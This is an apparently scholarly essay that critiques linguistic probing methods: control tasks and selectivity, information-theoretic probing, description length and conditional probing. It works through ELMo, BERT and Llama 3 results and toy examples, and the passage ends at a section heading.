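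## Must a probe that cannot memorise words rely on emergent properties?

Hewitt and Liang introduced selectivity to help researchers choose a probe, but they drew their boldest conclusion from comparing representations. ELMo has two layers above its word vectors. Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from the first layer than from the second, and the second barely beats an untrained contextualiser. Hewitt and Liang still conclude that the second layer's accuracy must come from something other than memorised words, because a probe on that layer is less able to memorise words but tags about as well. Subtracting the untrained contextualiser's accuracy would instead suggest that the layer holds almost nothing about parts of speech that random weights couldn't supply.

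Their baseline, Proj0, is an LSTM with random weights that reads ELMo's trained word vectors. They trained a linear probe and a probe with 1,000 hidden units on each representation. The table gives each probe's accuracy and selectivity. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the control accuracy.

| Probe | Representation | Real tags | Selectivity | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Proj0 | 96.3 | 20.6 | 75.7 |
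| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 71.2 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 65.2 |
| 1,000 units | Proj0 | 97.1 | 1.6 | 95.5 |
| 1,000 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 4.5 | 92.8 |
| 1,000 units | ELMo, second layer | 97.0 | 8.8 | 88.2 |

### The argument in steps

Hewitt and Liang give the argument in a few sentences. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

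1. A probe on ELMo's second layer tags about as accurately as the same probe on Proj0.
2. It does much worse on the control task with the second layer than with Proj0.
3. Control accuracy measures how well a probe can use word identity, so a probe on the second layer can't use word identity as a probe on Proj0 does.
4. A probe that can't get its accuracy from word identity must get it from emergent properties of the representation.
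5. Therefore the probe on the second layer relies on emergent properties, and the layer encodes something about parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang don't define "emergent". On the weakest reading that makes sense of the argument, an emergent property is structure in a representation that is more than a readable copy of the word's identity.

The first two premises are measurements, and both hold. But the tie in accuracy and the loss of memorising ability are clearest in different probes. The Stanford NLP Group post illustrates the tie with the larger probe, which scores 97.1 per cent on the Proj0 baseline and 97.0 on the second layer, but the 10.8-point selectivity gap it cites comes from the linear probe. The tie is closest with the larger probe, but its selectivity gap is only 7.2 points, and it can still memorise most words, getting 88.2 per cent of the random labels right on the second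 layer. The linear probe has more trouble memorising, but it scores 0.3 points higher on the second layer than on the baseline.

### Harder to read, but still readable

The third premise moves from "less able to use word identity" to "unable to use it as before", but the numbers support only the weaker statement. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained a probe with 64 intermediate units to name a word from its ELMo vector, choosing among 8,282 words from English web text. The probe named 85.0 per cent of words correctly from ELMo's word vectors, 81.5 per cent from the first layer and 72.9 per cent from the second. Even the score from the word vectors is well below 100 per cent, presumably because the probe can't name words that were absent from its training data. The second layer's score is about 86 per cent of the word vectors'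 score.

Hewitt and Liang claim that probes on the second layer "rely far less on word identities" than probes on Proj0. They also claim that the second-layer probes have to rely on something other than word identity. If word identity is only harder to read from the second layer, the first claim can be true while the probe still gets much of its accuracy from recognising words.

The gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random labels doesn't rescue the absolute claim. The linear probe on the second layer recalls 96.6 per cent of real tags and 65.2 per cent of random labels, but this doesn't show that at least 31.4 points come from something other than word identity. The control task requires much more exact knowledge of the word, so approximate knowledge that is often enough for tagging is rarely enough for the control task. If a probe confuses *oak* with *elm*, it still gives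 the right tag, since both are nouns, but it usually gives the wrong control label, because the two words drew their labels independently.

Pimentel and colleagues also note that the best possible solver for the control task has no learned parameters. It looks up the label that the word had in training, or gives the most common label if the word is new. Control accuracy therefore measures one particular use of word identity, as the key to a lookup table in which any word can have any label. Real tagging can use a word's identity in other ways, for example by combining it with a clue from the sentence.

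### From access to reliance

Control-task results alone don't establish the comparative claim. They measure how well a probe can use word identity when it has no other clues, not how much it relies on word identity when it tags real text, where other clues are available.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, tested reliance more directly. They trained probes for 17 datasets on BERT, on RoBERTa (a 2019 model of the same design), and on copies of both with random weights. They then removed the test items that a probe could have solved by memorising the training data. A probe that depends on memorised words should lose the most accuracy when tested on the remaining items.

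Probes on the random networks lost more accuracy than probes on the trained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets, including all three for part of speech. The gap was wide for chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases. The linear probe lost 12.0 per cent of its accuracy with BERT and 25.5 per cent with the random copy. For a probe with one intermediate layer, the losses were 10.4 and 32.4 per cent. The pattern reversed for predicting whether two words have a dependency link, though the differences there were mostly negligible.

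This supports the comparative claim for models other than ELMo, but not the absolute one, because probes on the trained networks lost accuracy too. Some of that loss may only mean that the remaining items are harder. The part-of-speech results also rest on few items, since Ray Choudhury and Kalra count 97.1 per cent of the Penn Treebank test items as solvable by memorisation. They define these as items that occur in training with only one label. That can't be quite right, because more than half of the tokens in *Wall Street Journal* text belong to types with several tags, so their filter was probably broader.

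Unlike Proj0, the random copies have random word vectors too, so they have no record of which words resemble each other. A trained network's advantage on the filtered items could come partly from this type-level knowledge.

### What the untrained baseline already knows

Proj0 keeps this kind of knowledge. Hewitt and Liang describe it as a baseline "without any linguistic knowledge learned from context". That is true of the random LSTM, but ELMo learned to compute the LSTM's input vectors while learning to predict words in context.

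The trained vectors seem to make a large difference. With a probe of 1,000 units, Zhang and Bowman's fully random LSTM reached 93.8 per cent and Proj0 reached 97.1. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and Bowman's networks had a vocabulary of only the 50,000 most frequent words in their training text and the two networks differ in other ways. But a gap of more than 3 points is large when only about 5 points separate a lookup from the best taggers.

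The tie therefore suggests that two trained layers add little for a tagging probe beyond what ELMo's word vectors and some random mixing provide. It is not evidence that ELMo's second layer lacks information about parts of speech. This reading makes the result that Hewitt and Liang set out to explain less puzzling.

A probe's accuracy on the second layer could also come from the word vectors, since ELMo computes that layer from them. If the vectors already place nouns near nouns and verbs near verbs, the upper layers could keep this grouping while losing some of the differences between individual words. A probe would then tag well and do worse on the control task, even if the second layer had added no information about parts of speech.

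### The dependency results

Hewitt and Liang report that probes are more selective on the second layer than on the first for both tagging and dependency edges. They call this "consistent across all probes", but their dependency figures include an exception. The control column was again calculated by subtraction.

| Probe | Representation | Real heads | Selectivity | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
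| Bilinear | Proj0 | 79.9 | −4.3 | 84.2 |
| Bilinear | ELMo, first layer | 89.7 | 6.7 | 83.0 |
| Bilinear | ELMo, second layer | 84.5 | 6.2 | 78.3 |
| One intermediate layer | Proj0 | 86.5 | −9.0 | 95.5 |
| One intermediate layer | ELMo, first layer | 92.5 | −1.0 | 93.5 |
| One intermediate layer | ELMo, second layer | 89.5 | 1.4 | 88.1 |

The bilinear probe is half a point less selective on the second layer than on the first. Elsewhere in the paper, Hewitt and Liang report an accuracy of 89.0 and a selectivity of 6.6 for this probe on the first layer, so their figures for the same setting vary by up to 0.7 points. The half-point difference is within that variation, so it is fair to treat the two layers as equally selective.

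In tagging, control accuracy fell from the first layer to the second while real accuracy barely changed. With the bilinear probe, both accuracies fell by about 5 points. This could be because the probe had been using word identity to find heads, or because sentence structure is harder to extract from the second layer with a bilinear function. Selectivity is the same in either case, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

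For dependency edges, ELMo's second layer beats the Proj0 baseline by 4.6 points with the bilinear probe and by 3 points with the larger one. This comparison alone favours ELMo, so the argument about emergent properties isn't needed.

### Three toy codes

The fourth premise leaves only two possible sources of accuracy, word identity and emergent properties. The toy corpus of 100 tokens shows what this leaves out. It has 30 tokens of *dog*, 20 of *tree*, 30 of *eat* and 20 of *walk*, which is a noun in 8 of them. Consider three representations, each far simpler than a real one:

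- The identity code has a different symbol for each of the four words.
- The type-class code has one symbol for *dog* and *tree* and another for *eat* and *walk*, whatever the sentence.
- The contextual code has one symbol for every token used as a noun and another for every token used as a verb, so *walk* gets different symbols in *a long walk* and *they walk home*.

The control task randomly assigns each word one of two labels. Four words can be labelled in 16 equally likely ways, and the control scores below are averages over all of them. In every case, the probe learns the most common label for each symbol.

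| Code | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity code | 92 | 100 | −8 |
| Type-class code | 92 | 80 | 12 |
| Contextual code | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The identity code is the earlier four-number vector under another name, and its scores are the same whatever labels the words draw.

On the real tags, the type-class code produces the same eight errors as the identity code, because *walk* always has the verb symbol. Each symbol in the type-class code covers 50 tokens, 30 of one word and 20 of another. Half the time, the two words draw the same label and the probe gets all 50 right. Otherwise, it can only match the more frequent word and gets 30 right. The probe therefore averages 40 correct per symbol, or 80 in all.

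The noun symbol of the contextual code covers 30 tokens of *dog*, 20 of *tree* and 8 of *walk*. The probe gets all 58 right if the three words draw the same label. If one word's label differs from the other two, the probe gets 50 right when that word is *walk*, 38 when it is *tree* and 30 when it is *dog*. The average of these four cases is 44. The verb symbol covers 30 tokens of *eat* and 12 of *walk*, with an average of 36, so the two averages again add up to 80.

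Switching from the identity code to the type-class code reproduces the pattern in ELMo. Real accuracy stays at 92, control accuracy drops by 20 points, and selectivity rises by as much. By Hewitt and Liang's reasoning, a probe on the type-class code must rely on emergent properties. It does in the weakest sense of the phrase, because someone or something had to work out that *eat* belongs with *walk*, not *dog*. A network that worked this out from plain text would have learned something real about English.

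But the type-class code contains no information that the identity code lacks, because anyone who knows the word can work out its class. The class doesn't reveal the word, so selectivity rose only because information was lost. The type-class code also can't distinguish the two uses of *walk*, which is the only distinction in the toy corpus that a tagger needs the sentence to make.

The control task can't separate the type-class code from the contextual code either, since both score 80 on it. The contextual code is more selective only because it gets 8 more of the real tags right, which the accuracies already show. A probe that fails to learn arbitrary labels can't be using a free lookup table, in which each word can have any tag, but it could still rely on a fixed grouping of word types.

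ELMo's second layer can't be a pure type-class code. If it were, a probe on real English could score little more than a lookup's 92 per cent, apart from gains on unseen words whose spelling reveals their class. The linear probe scores 96.6 per cent, so some of its accuracy almost certainly comes from the sentence. But this evidence comes from comparing accuracy with a lookup, not from selectivity. Proj0 also beats the lookup, with 96.3 per cent, although its contextualiser is untrained.

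### The same gap in Llama 3

Researchers still infer from a large selectivity that word identity matters little. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, studied Llama-3-8B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each of the model's vectors using a small number of active features out of 131,072. They trained probes to predict 17 parts of speech from the features of vectors at layer 30, close to the output. Accuracy was 88 per cent on the real tags and 54 per cent when each word type had a random tag. They conclude from this 34-point gap that "lexical identity plays a minor role".

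A probe on Llama's input embeddings, which the model looks up before it processes any of the sentence, also scored 88 per cent. So a representation with no access to context matches the score that the selectivity result was supposed to explain. A probe on the full layer-30 vectors, without the autoencoder, scored 92 per cent.

The tie shows that facts about word types are enough to reach this accuracy (strictly, facts about the first fragment of each word, which is what the embedding represents). It doesn't prove that the features lack context, since two probes can reach the same score in different ways. Bondielli and colleagues reason that a probe relying only on word identity would learn the random labels as well as the real ones. This is true of the identity code but not of the type-class code. Their probe also had a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, which makes a long list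 of arbitrary labels especially hard to store.

Other results in the same paper point to type-level information. The features for verbs and nouns overlap in pairs such as *to drink* and *the drink*, which would happen if some features responded to the word form rather than its role in the sentence. Bondielli and colleagues also acknowledge that a few features, each tied to one word, could cover a small class with fixed forms, such as determiners, without any general category.

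### Recognising the neighbours

A probe might also learn its task using only information about which words are nearby, which Kunz and Kuhlmann call the context-only hypothesis. The network would then only have to preserve the identities of those words, and the probe itself would learn the grammar from them.

Their experiments make this possibility hard to dismiss. The probe identified the previous word correctly 34.9 per cent of the time and the next word 33.7 per cent from ELMo's second layer, compared with 11 to 12 per cent from the word vectors. They consider these estimates conservative, because a probe that misses the exact neighbour may still recover a similar word, which would be almost as useful for many tasks.

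Control tasks can't test whether a probe relies on recognising neighbouring words. Each control label depends only on the word itself, so the neighbours don't help to predict it. A probe that tagged words entirely by recognising their neighbours would therefore do badly on the control task and look highly selective. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that control tasks measure only a probe's capacity to memorise.

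The best opposing evidence is Zhang and Bowman's finding that trained networks support better tagging than untrained ones, even though neighbouring words are harder to recover from them. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's results for ELMo, accuracy at recovering neighbouring words also falls from about 44 per cent on the first layer to about 34 per cent on the second, while tagging accuracy hardly changes. If tagging depended only on exact copies of the neighbours, its accuracy should have fallen more.

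Kunz and Kuhlmann reply that a trained network may keep a better compression of the context than a random one, even if single words are harder to recover from it. That is possible, but it weakens the hypothesis, because a compression that merges *a*, *the* and *my* and records only that one of them came before is already close to a grammatical category.

### What "emergent" has to mean

An emergent property could mean anything in the representation that lets a probe tag well without memorising a tag for each word. The argument then works reasonably well for the linear probe, whose control accuracy is far below its tagging accuracy. It works less well for the probe with 1,000 units, which can memorise the tags of most words. But this definition also counts a fixed grouping of word types as emergent, and ELMo's second layer may have inherited that grouping from the word vectors.

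If an emergent property only has to reflect the word's role in its sentence, the 96.6 per cent accuracy is good evidence that the representation has one. The fall in control accuracy adds nothing to that evidence. If the property must also be something that ELMo's upper layers learned, the argument doesn't establish it, because Proj0 matches the result with trained word vectors and random mixing. To settle that, researchers would have to measure what a layer adds to a probe that already has the word, as later work did for ELMo.

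In the Stanford NLP Group post, Hewitt suggests that the first ELMo layer may have higher tagging accuracy than the second because it gives easier access to word identity, but adds that the selectivity result "does not confirm this hypothesis; it merely reopens the question". Hewitt should have been equally cautious in concluding from the comparison with Proj0 that the probe "must" rely on emergent properties, because that conclusion rests on the same kind of evidence, a difference in selectivity between two representations.

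An example in *Understanding AI from the Inside* undermines the survey's own rule that high selectivity indicates genuine encoding. The survey lists word frequency as a feature that correlates with part of speech and could mislead a probe. If a representation contained only each word's frequency, a probe would still predict the real tags better than by guessing, because very common words are often determiners, prepositions or pronouns, and rare words are often nouns. Random labels are unrelated to frequency, so the probe could learn them only for the few words common enough to be identified by their frequency. The probe would therefore be selective even though the representation did not encode part of speech.

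## The case that learning the task and finding it encoded are the same

Hewitt and Liang attribute a probe's accuracy partly to the network, which may have encoded a property, and partly to the probe, which may have learned it from labelled examples. Pimentel and colleagues argue that there is no such division. On their account, probing measures how much information a representation carries about the tag, and a probe measures this by learning the task as well as it can. They therefore recommend the best-performing probe available, however large.

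### Probing as measuring information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If $T$ is a token's tag, its entropy is

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

where $p(t)$ is the share of tokens with tag $t$. The toy corpus has 58 nouns and 42 verbs, so $H(T)$ is 0.98 bits, just under the one bit of a fair coin toss. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation $R$. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

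$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Suppose $R$ identifies only the word. *Dog*, *tree* and *eat* each have one possible tag, so they leave no uncertainty. *Walk* has two possible tags, split 60–40, which leaves 0.97 bits, but only 20 of the 100 tokens are *walk*. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.2 × 0.97, or 0.19 bits. Word identity supplies 0.79 of the 0.98 bits, and the rest of the sentence supplies the other 0.19.

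### Why the best probe gives the best estimate

Nobody can calculate $I(T;R)$ directly for a real network, because that would require the true probability of every tag given every vector. A probe provides estimated probabilities $q$ instead. Its cross-entropy, $H_q(T \mid R)$, is the average of $-\log_2 q$ for the correct tag. This is the loss in Zhu and Rudzicz's equation, so it equals the true remaining uncertainty, $H(T \mid R)$, plus the distance between the true probabilities and the probe's. That distance is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never lower than the true remaining uncertainty (apart from sampling error in the test data). It follows that

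$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest one.

For example, suppose two probes are trained on the toy identity code. The first correctly gives *walk* a 60 per cent chance of being a verb and recovers the full 0.79 bits. The second is overconfident and assigns 90 per cent. Both label every *walk* as a verb and reach 92 per cent accuracy, but the second probe's cross-entropy is 0.28 bits instead of 0.19, so it recovers only 0.70 bits. It therefore underestimates the information in the same representation.

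Hewitt and Liang asked whether high accuracy shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. A probe can learn to predict tags on new sentences only if the vectors carry information about tags, so learning the task and finding the information are the same thing.

The argument is valid, but it depends on a broad meaning of "encode". The identity code encodes part of speech in this sense because the word supplies 0.79 bits of information about it, even though nothing in the code groups *dog* with *tree*. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether the network had grouped words this way.

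### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs a baseline. They keep the real tags and use a control function, $c$, to simplify the representation, whereas a control task replaces only the tags. In their main example, $c$ recovers the word type from a contextual vector and then looks up a fixed vector for that word, which removes all information from the rest of the sentence.

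By the data processing inequality, $c(R)$ can't hold more information about the tag than $R$ does. The gain is the information that the control function removes:

$$\mathcal{G}(T,R,c) = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

Since $R$ determines $c(R)$, the gain also equals $I(T;R \mid c(R))$, the information about $T$ that $R$ adds beyond $c(R)$. In the toy corpus, a representation that gives both the word and its role in the sentence contains all 0.98 bits of information about $T$. The word alone contains 0.79 bits, so the gain is 0.19 bits.

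Zhu and Rudzicz showed that cross-entropy versions of gain and selectivity have similar estimation errors, and are equivalent under idealised assumptions about the random labels, as Mao, Yu and colleagues report in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026).

### A representation holds as much as its sentence

A control function can recover the word only if different words never share a vector. Pimentel and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every token in every sentence has a unique vector. They consider this mild because two vectors of real numbers are vanishingly unlikely to be identical, ignoring that computers round numbers. The toy codes break the assumption, since each has only two or four symbols.

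Their most striking result follows from it. Let $S$ be the sentence and $f(S)$ the vectors that the network computes from it.

1. The network computes the vectors from the sentence alone, so they can't hold more information about the tag than the sentence does: $I(T;S) \ge I(T;f(S))$.
2. No two sentences share the same vectors, so some function $f^{-1}$ turns the vectors back into the sentence. Its output can't hold more information than the vectors do: $I(T;f(S)) \ge I(T;f^{-1}(f(S)))$.
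3. That output is the original sentence, so the last quantity is $I(T;S)$ again. The information in the vectors is therefore neither more nor less than the information in the sentence:

$$I(T;f(S)) = I(T;S)$$

The same holds for a single token's vector, because it too identifies the whole sentence.

The proof holds even if the network has learned nothing. A perfect probe would get the same result from BERT, from a copy of BERT with random weights and from the plain sentence, as long as the vectors were unique. The gain over word identity would be $I(T;S \mid W)$, the information that the sentence $S$ gives about the tag $T$ beyond the word type $W$, which is a property of the language. In the toy corpus, it is 0.19 bits for any network with unique vectors. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe gives insight into language but not into the representations.

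If the vectors are unique, the theorem guarantees that the information is present before anyone trains a probe, so a probe's success adds no evidence of it. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophy paper, repeats the common view that such success is good evidence. How well the full input can predict the property is still a useful ceiling for probe scores, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares scores with both this ceiling and a baseline.

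In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the uniqueness assumption for decoder-only transformers, the most common type of language model. These models, which include GPT-2 and Llama, read text from left to right. Their proof shows that the probability of two different texts producing the same vector at the last position is zero, both at random initialisation and after training. They also compared 100,000 texts in about 5 billion pairs and found no matches in any model they tested.

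They then used an algorithm to recover texts from the vectors at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small. At each position, the algorithm tries possible next tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. It recovered every token of 100 texts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per text.

In a left-to-right model, however, a token's vector depends only on the text so far. The vector for *back* in *the back* is the same whether the next word is *seat* or *of*, so no probe on that vector can always tell the adjective from the noun. The theorem still applies, but with the text so far in place of the sentence.

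### Eleven languages

Real probes are far from perfect. In a 2020 experiment, Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information they could recover from multilingual BERT, an early language model. For each language and representation, they trained 50 probes of different sizes and settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. They compared BERT with two type-level baselines: fastText vectors, and one-hot vectors, which initially only identify the word.

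The table gives the uncertainty about a token's part of speech in bits, first without any vector and then with each kind of vector. The last column gives BERT's estimated gain over fastText. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Language | No vector | BERT | fastText | One-hot | BERT's gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
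| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Indonesian | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.03 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| Marathi | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 0.14 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 |
| Telugu | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

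FastText matched or beat BERT in six of the eleven languages. BERT beat fastText in every language on dependency labels, which name a word's relation to its head, such as subject or object. But Pimentel and colleagues stress that its advantage was at most 12 per cent.

That percentage makes the contribution of context look small because it is a share of the initial uncertainty, most of which the word alone removes. For English dependency labels, fastText left 1.00 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of what fastText left. For English parts of speech, BERT removed about two fifths.

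The negative gains can't be true values, since $R$ always holds at least as much information as $c(R)$. They arise because each cross-entropy includes its own probe's error:

$$\text{true gain} = \text{estimated gain} + \text{error of BERT probe} - \text{error of fastText probe}$$

The estimated gain for Turkish is −0.13 bits. The true gain is at least zero, so the BERT probe's error must exceed the fastText probe's by at least 0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues blame the limited training data. Each probe gives a lower bound on the information in its own representation, but the difference between these two bounds is not a bound on the gain.

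The two baselines show how large these errors can be. As long as each word has its own vector, fastText and one-hot vectors hold the same information about the tag. Yet the English estimates for them differ by 0.25 bits, more than BERT's gain over fastText. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the one-hot probe has to guess the tags of words it didn't see in training. The estimates therefore depend heavily on how easily a probe can learn from the vectors, which mutual information doesn't measure.

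### In defence of memorisation

Pimentel and colleagues make three objections to control tasks. The first is that a control task removes ambiguity. In English, *love* is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The second is that a pure lookup is the best possible solution, which makes the task a poor imitation of language. The third is that choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, when a large part of knowing a language is memorising things such as words.

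The third objection is right about speakers and taggers, but it doesn't settle what a network has encoded. A child who knows that *eat* is a verb learned this from hearing English, so the knowledge is evidence about the child. The toy probe on the identity code memorised the same fact from a researcher's labels and stores it in its own weights, so its knowledge isn't evidence about the code. Hewitt and Liang want to know whether such knowledge is in the network or in the probe.

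The two sides also disagree about ELMo. With a larger probe, ELMo's second layer did no better than the baseline, and Hewitt and Liang saw this as a reason to consider selectivity. Pimentel and colleagues see it as a reason to use an even stronger probe. They add that the linear probe's better result for ELMo shows only that the information may be more accessible there. (They describe the baseline as ELMo's word vectors, but it was Proj0.)

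Their theorem undermines the advice to use a stronger probe. If the vectors in Proj0 and in ELMo's second layer are both unique, each holds all the information in the sentence, and a perfect probe would score the same on both. Strengthening the probe would eventually make the two scores equal without revealing anything about what ELMo had learned.

### Ease of extraction

The natural reply is that researchers already accepted that sentences contain information about their own grammar, and wanted to know whether a network makes that information easier to use. Mao and colleagues give the example of a maths problem with one correct answer. The problem determines the answer, so training has no uncertainty to remove, but a model may still be unable to work the answer out. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction about a model's vectors, which identify the input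 text even though computing it from them efficiently is difficult.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract, and they recommend that future work focus on ease of extraction. But they object that nobody had defined it properly. Counting a probe's layers isn't enough, since a probe with one intermediate layer can represent essentially any function if that layer is wide enough.

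In the same year, Voita and Titov proposed measuring description length, the number of bits Alice needs to send the tags to Bob, who already has the vectors. Tags that her probe predicts confidently and correctly take very few bits to send, but Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total also includes the bits needed to communicate it.

Voita and Titov calculated it in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends a description of the probe's weights and then the tags. In the online code, she never sends the probe. She sends a small first block of tags at a flat rate, and she and Bob each train the same probe on it. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, then both retrain on all the tags so far, and so on. The total is

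$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K - \sum_{j=2}^{m} \sum_{(r,t) \in B_j} \log_2 q_j(t \mid r)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible tags, $B_1$ to $B_m$ are the blocks, $|B_1|$ is the number of tokens in the first block, and $q_j$ is the probe trained on every block before $B_j$. Each token has a vector $r$ and a tag $t$. If a probe learns quickly from a few examples, the later blocks are cheap and the total is short.

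The table shows their results for ELMo on the Penn Treebank, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell lists the result on the real tags first and the result on the control task second.

| Representation | Accuracy (per cent) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
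| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Description length was more stable than accuracy. Changing only the random seed could reverse which of ELMo's two layers had the higher accuracy, but their description lengths remained clearly different.

However, a short description length doesn't show that the network used the sentence. Even with the word vectors, which contain no context, the real tags took fewer bits than the random ones, because knowledge about word types is enough to make tags easier to learn. The measure can distinguish a simple rule from an arbitrary list of words, but the rule may still be about words alone.

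Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a version that had random layers above the word vectors. On a larger collection of text, the online code for part-of-speech tags took 462 kilobits with the word vectors, 294 with the random layers and 192 with the trained first layer. They say the random network benefited less than half as much from context as the trained one on every task. Their online figures for parts of speech support this, but by the variational code the random layers provided nearly 60 per cent of the improvement in compression. If the vectors are unique, the trained and random layers hold the same information, so they differ only in how easily the probe learns from them.

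### Later answers

Pimentel soon revised his own position. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, say that the earlier analysis described only the limit of unlimited data, where "there is no point in using pre-trained functions". They proposed measuring what a learner can extract after seeing a set $d_N$ of $N$ labelled examples:

$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N)$$

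Both terms of this quantity are cross-entropies, which compare the learner's beliefs with the true frequencies. The data processing inequality doesn't apply to it, so a network can increase it by turning a sentence into something easier to learn from. It can also be negative. BERT and similar models gave negative values with very few examples of English dependency labels because the probes overfitted, while fastText vectors still helped. With more data, random word vectors slowly approached fastText on English part-of-speech tagging, as they should if both identify the word.

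Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their measure to description length, which keeps growing as the dataset grows. This growth makes it hard to compare datasets of different sizes, but it isn't a problem when comparing two representations on the same data. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), which uses the online code to study features of speech sounds, avoids the problem by dividing the number of bits needed to send all the labels with a uniform code by the description length.

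Some recent work still treats a probe's score as a measure of information. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) describes training a probe as estimating mutual information. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs of left-to-right language models, uses a probe's F1 score to measure "information content" and finds more of it in larger models. Larger models almost certainly don't contain more information in Shannon's sense, because models of every size preserve the text so far. They probably make the information easier to extract.

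*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which Pimentel co-authored, shows the danger of unlimited probes in a related method, where researchers try to match a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. They test a match by replacing some states with those from another input and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the matching function can be arbitrarily complex, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs have different internal states. They even found perfect matches in language models with random weights. As training progressed, simpler functions were enough, so the evidence of learning came from the complexity of the function rather than the perfect score.

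Mao and colleagues return to the distinction between finding a capability and teaching it. They trained language models on arithmetic with random rewards. They compared a version of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, from the end of its main training with one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun to add more specialised data. Both trained on the same responses with the same rewards. When the later version had produced the responses, its accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the earlier one. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the difference must come from the models themselves. This supports Hewitt and Liang's distinction only indirectly, because the method retrains the model instead of reading frozen vectors, and the experiments didn't cover parts of speech.

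## The case for counting only what the word does not explain

A representation could contain exactly the information that word identity doesn't provide and still score below a baseline that has only the word. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) imagine a representation that contains only the part-of-speech tags that the word doesn't determine. Few tokens have such tags, so a probe on this representation does worse than a probe on plain word vectors. Subtracting the word-vector score from the representation's score then gives a negative result, even though the representation contains the only tags that require the rest of the sentence.

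Their solution is to give the word to both probes. If $B$ is the baseline vector, usually a non-contextual embedding of the word, and $R$ is the representation, conditional probing has three steps:

1. Join $B$ and $R$ end to end, and train a probe on the longer vector.
2. Join $B$ to a row of zeros as long as $R$, and train the same kind of probe on that.
3. Subtract the score of the probe with zeros from the score of the probe with $R$.

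The zeros are only a placeholder, so any constant would work, and a researcher could also train that probe on $B$ alone. Because both probes receive the word, $R$ is neither credited for repeating what $B$ supplies nor penalized for lacking it.

Adding a fourth code, the exception code, to the other three shows the difference in the toy corpus. It has one symbol for the 8 noun uses of *walk* and another for the remaining 92 tokens. For each code, the table gives the percentage of tags that a probe gets right from that code alone, followed by the code's advantage over word identity, in percentage points, as calculated by each method.

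| Code | Alone | By subtraction | Given the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity code | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Type-class code | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Contextual code | 100 | 8 | 8 |
| Exception code | 58 | −34 | 8 |

The exception code is nearly useless on its own. The 92 unmarked tokens include 50 nouns and 42 verbs, so a probe given only the code labels them all as nouns and scores no better than one that labels every word a noun. A probe given both the code and the word can score perfectly, because it can learn that *walk* is a verb unless the code marks it as an exception.

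Unlike the control task, conditional probing separates the type-class code, which adds nothing to the word, from the contextual code.

Pimentel and colleagues' gain is also defined as a conditional quantity. But Hewitt and colleagues point out that Pimentel and colleagues estimated it with two separate probes, which in practice means subtracting one probe's result from the other's. With a perfect probe, it wouldn't matter whether we conditioned or subtracted as long as $R$ still identified the word, because the probe could recover $B$ from $R$. A linear probe may be unable to do this, and then subtraction lowers a representation's score because the word is hard to read from it.

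### Information for a limited reader

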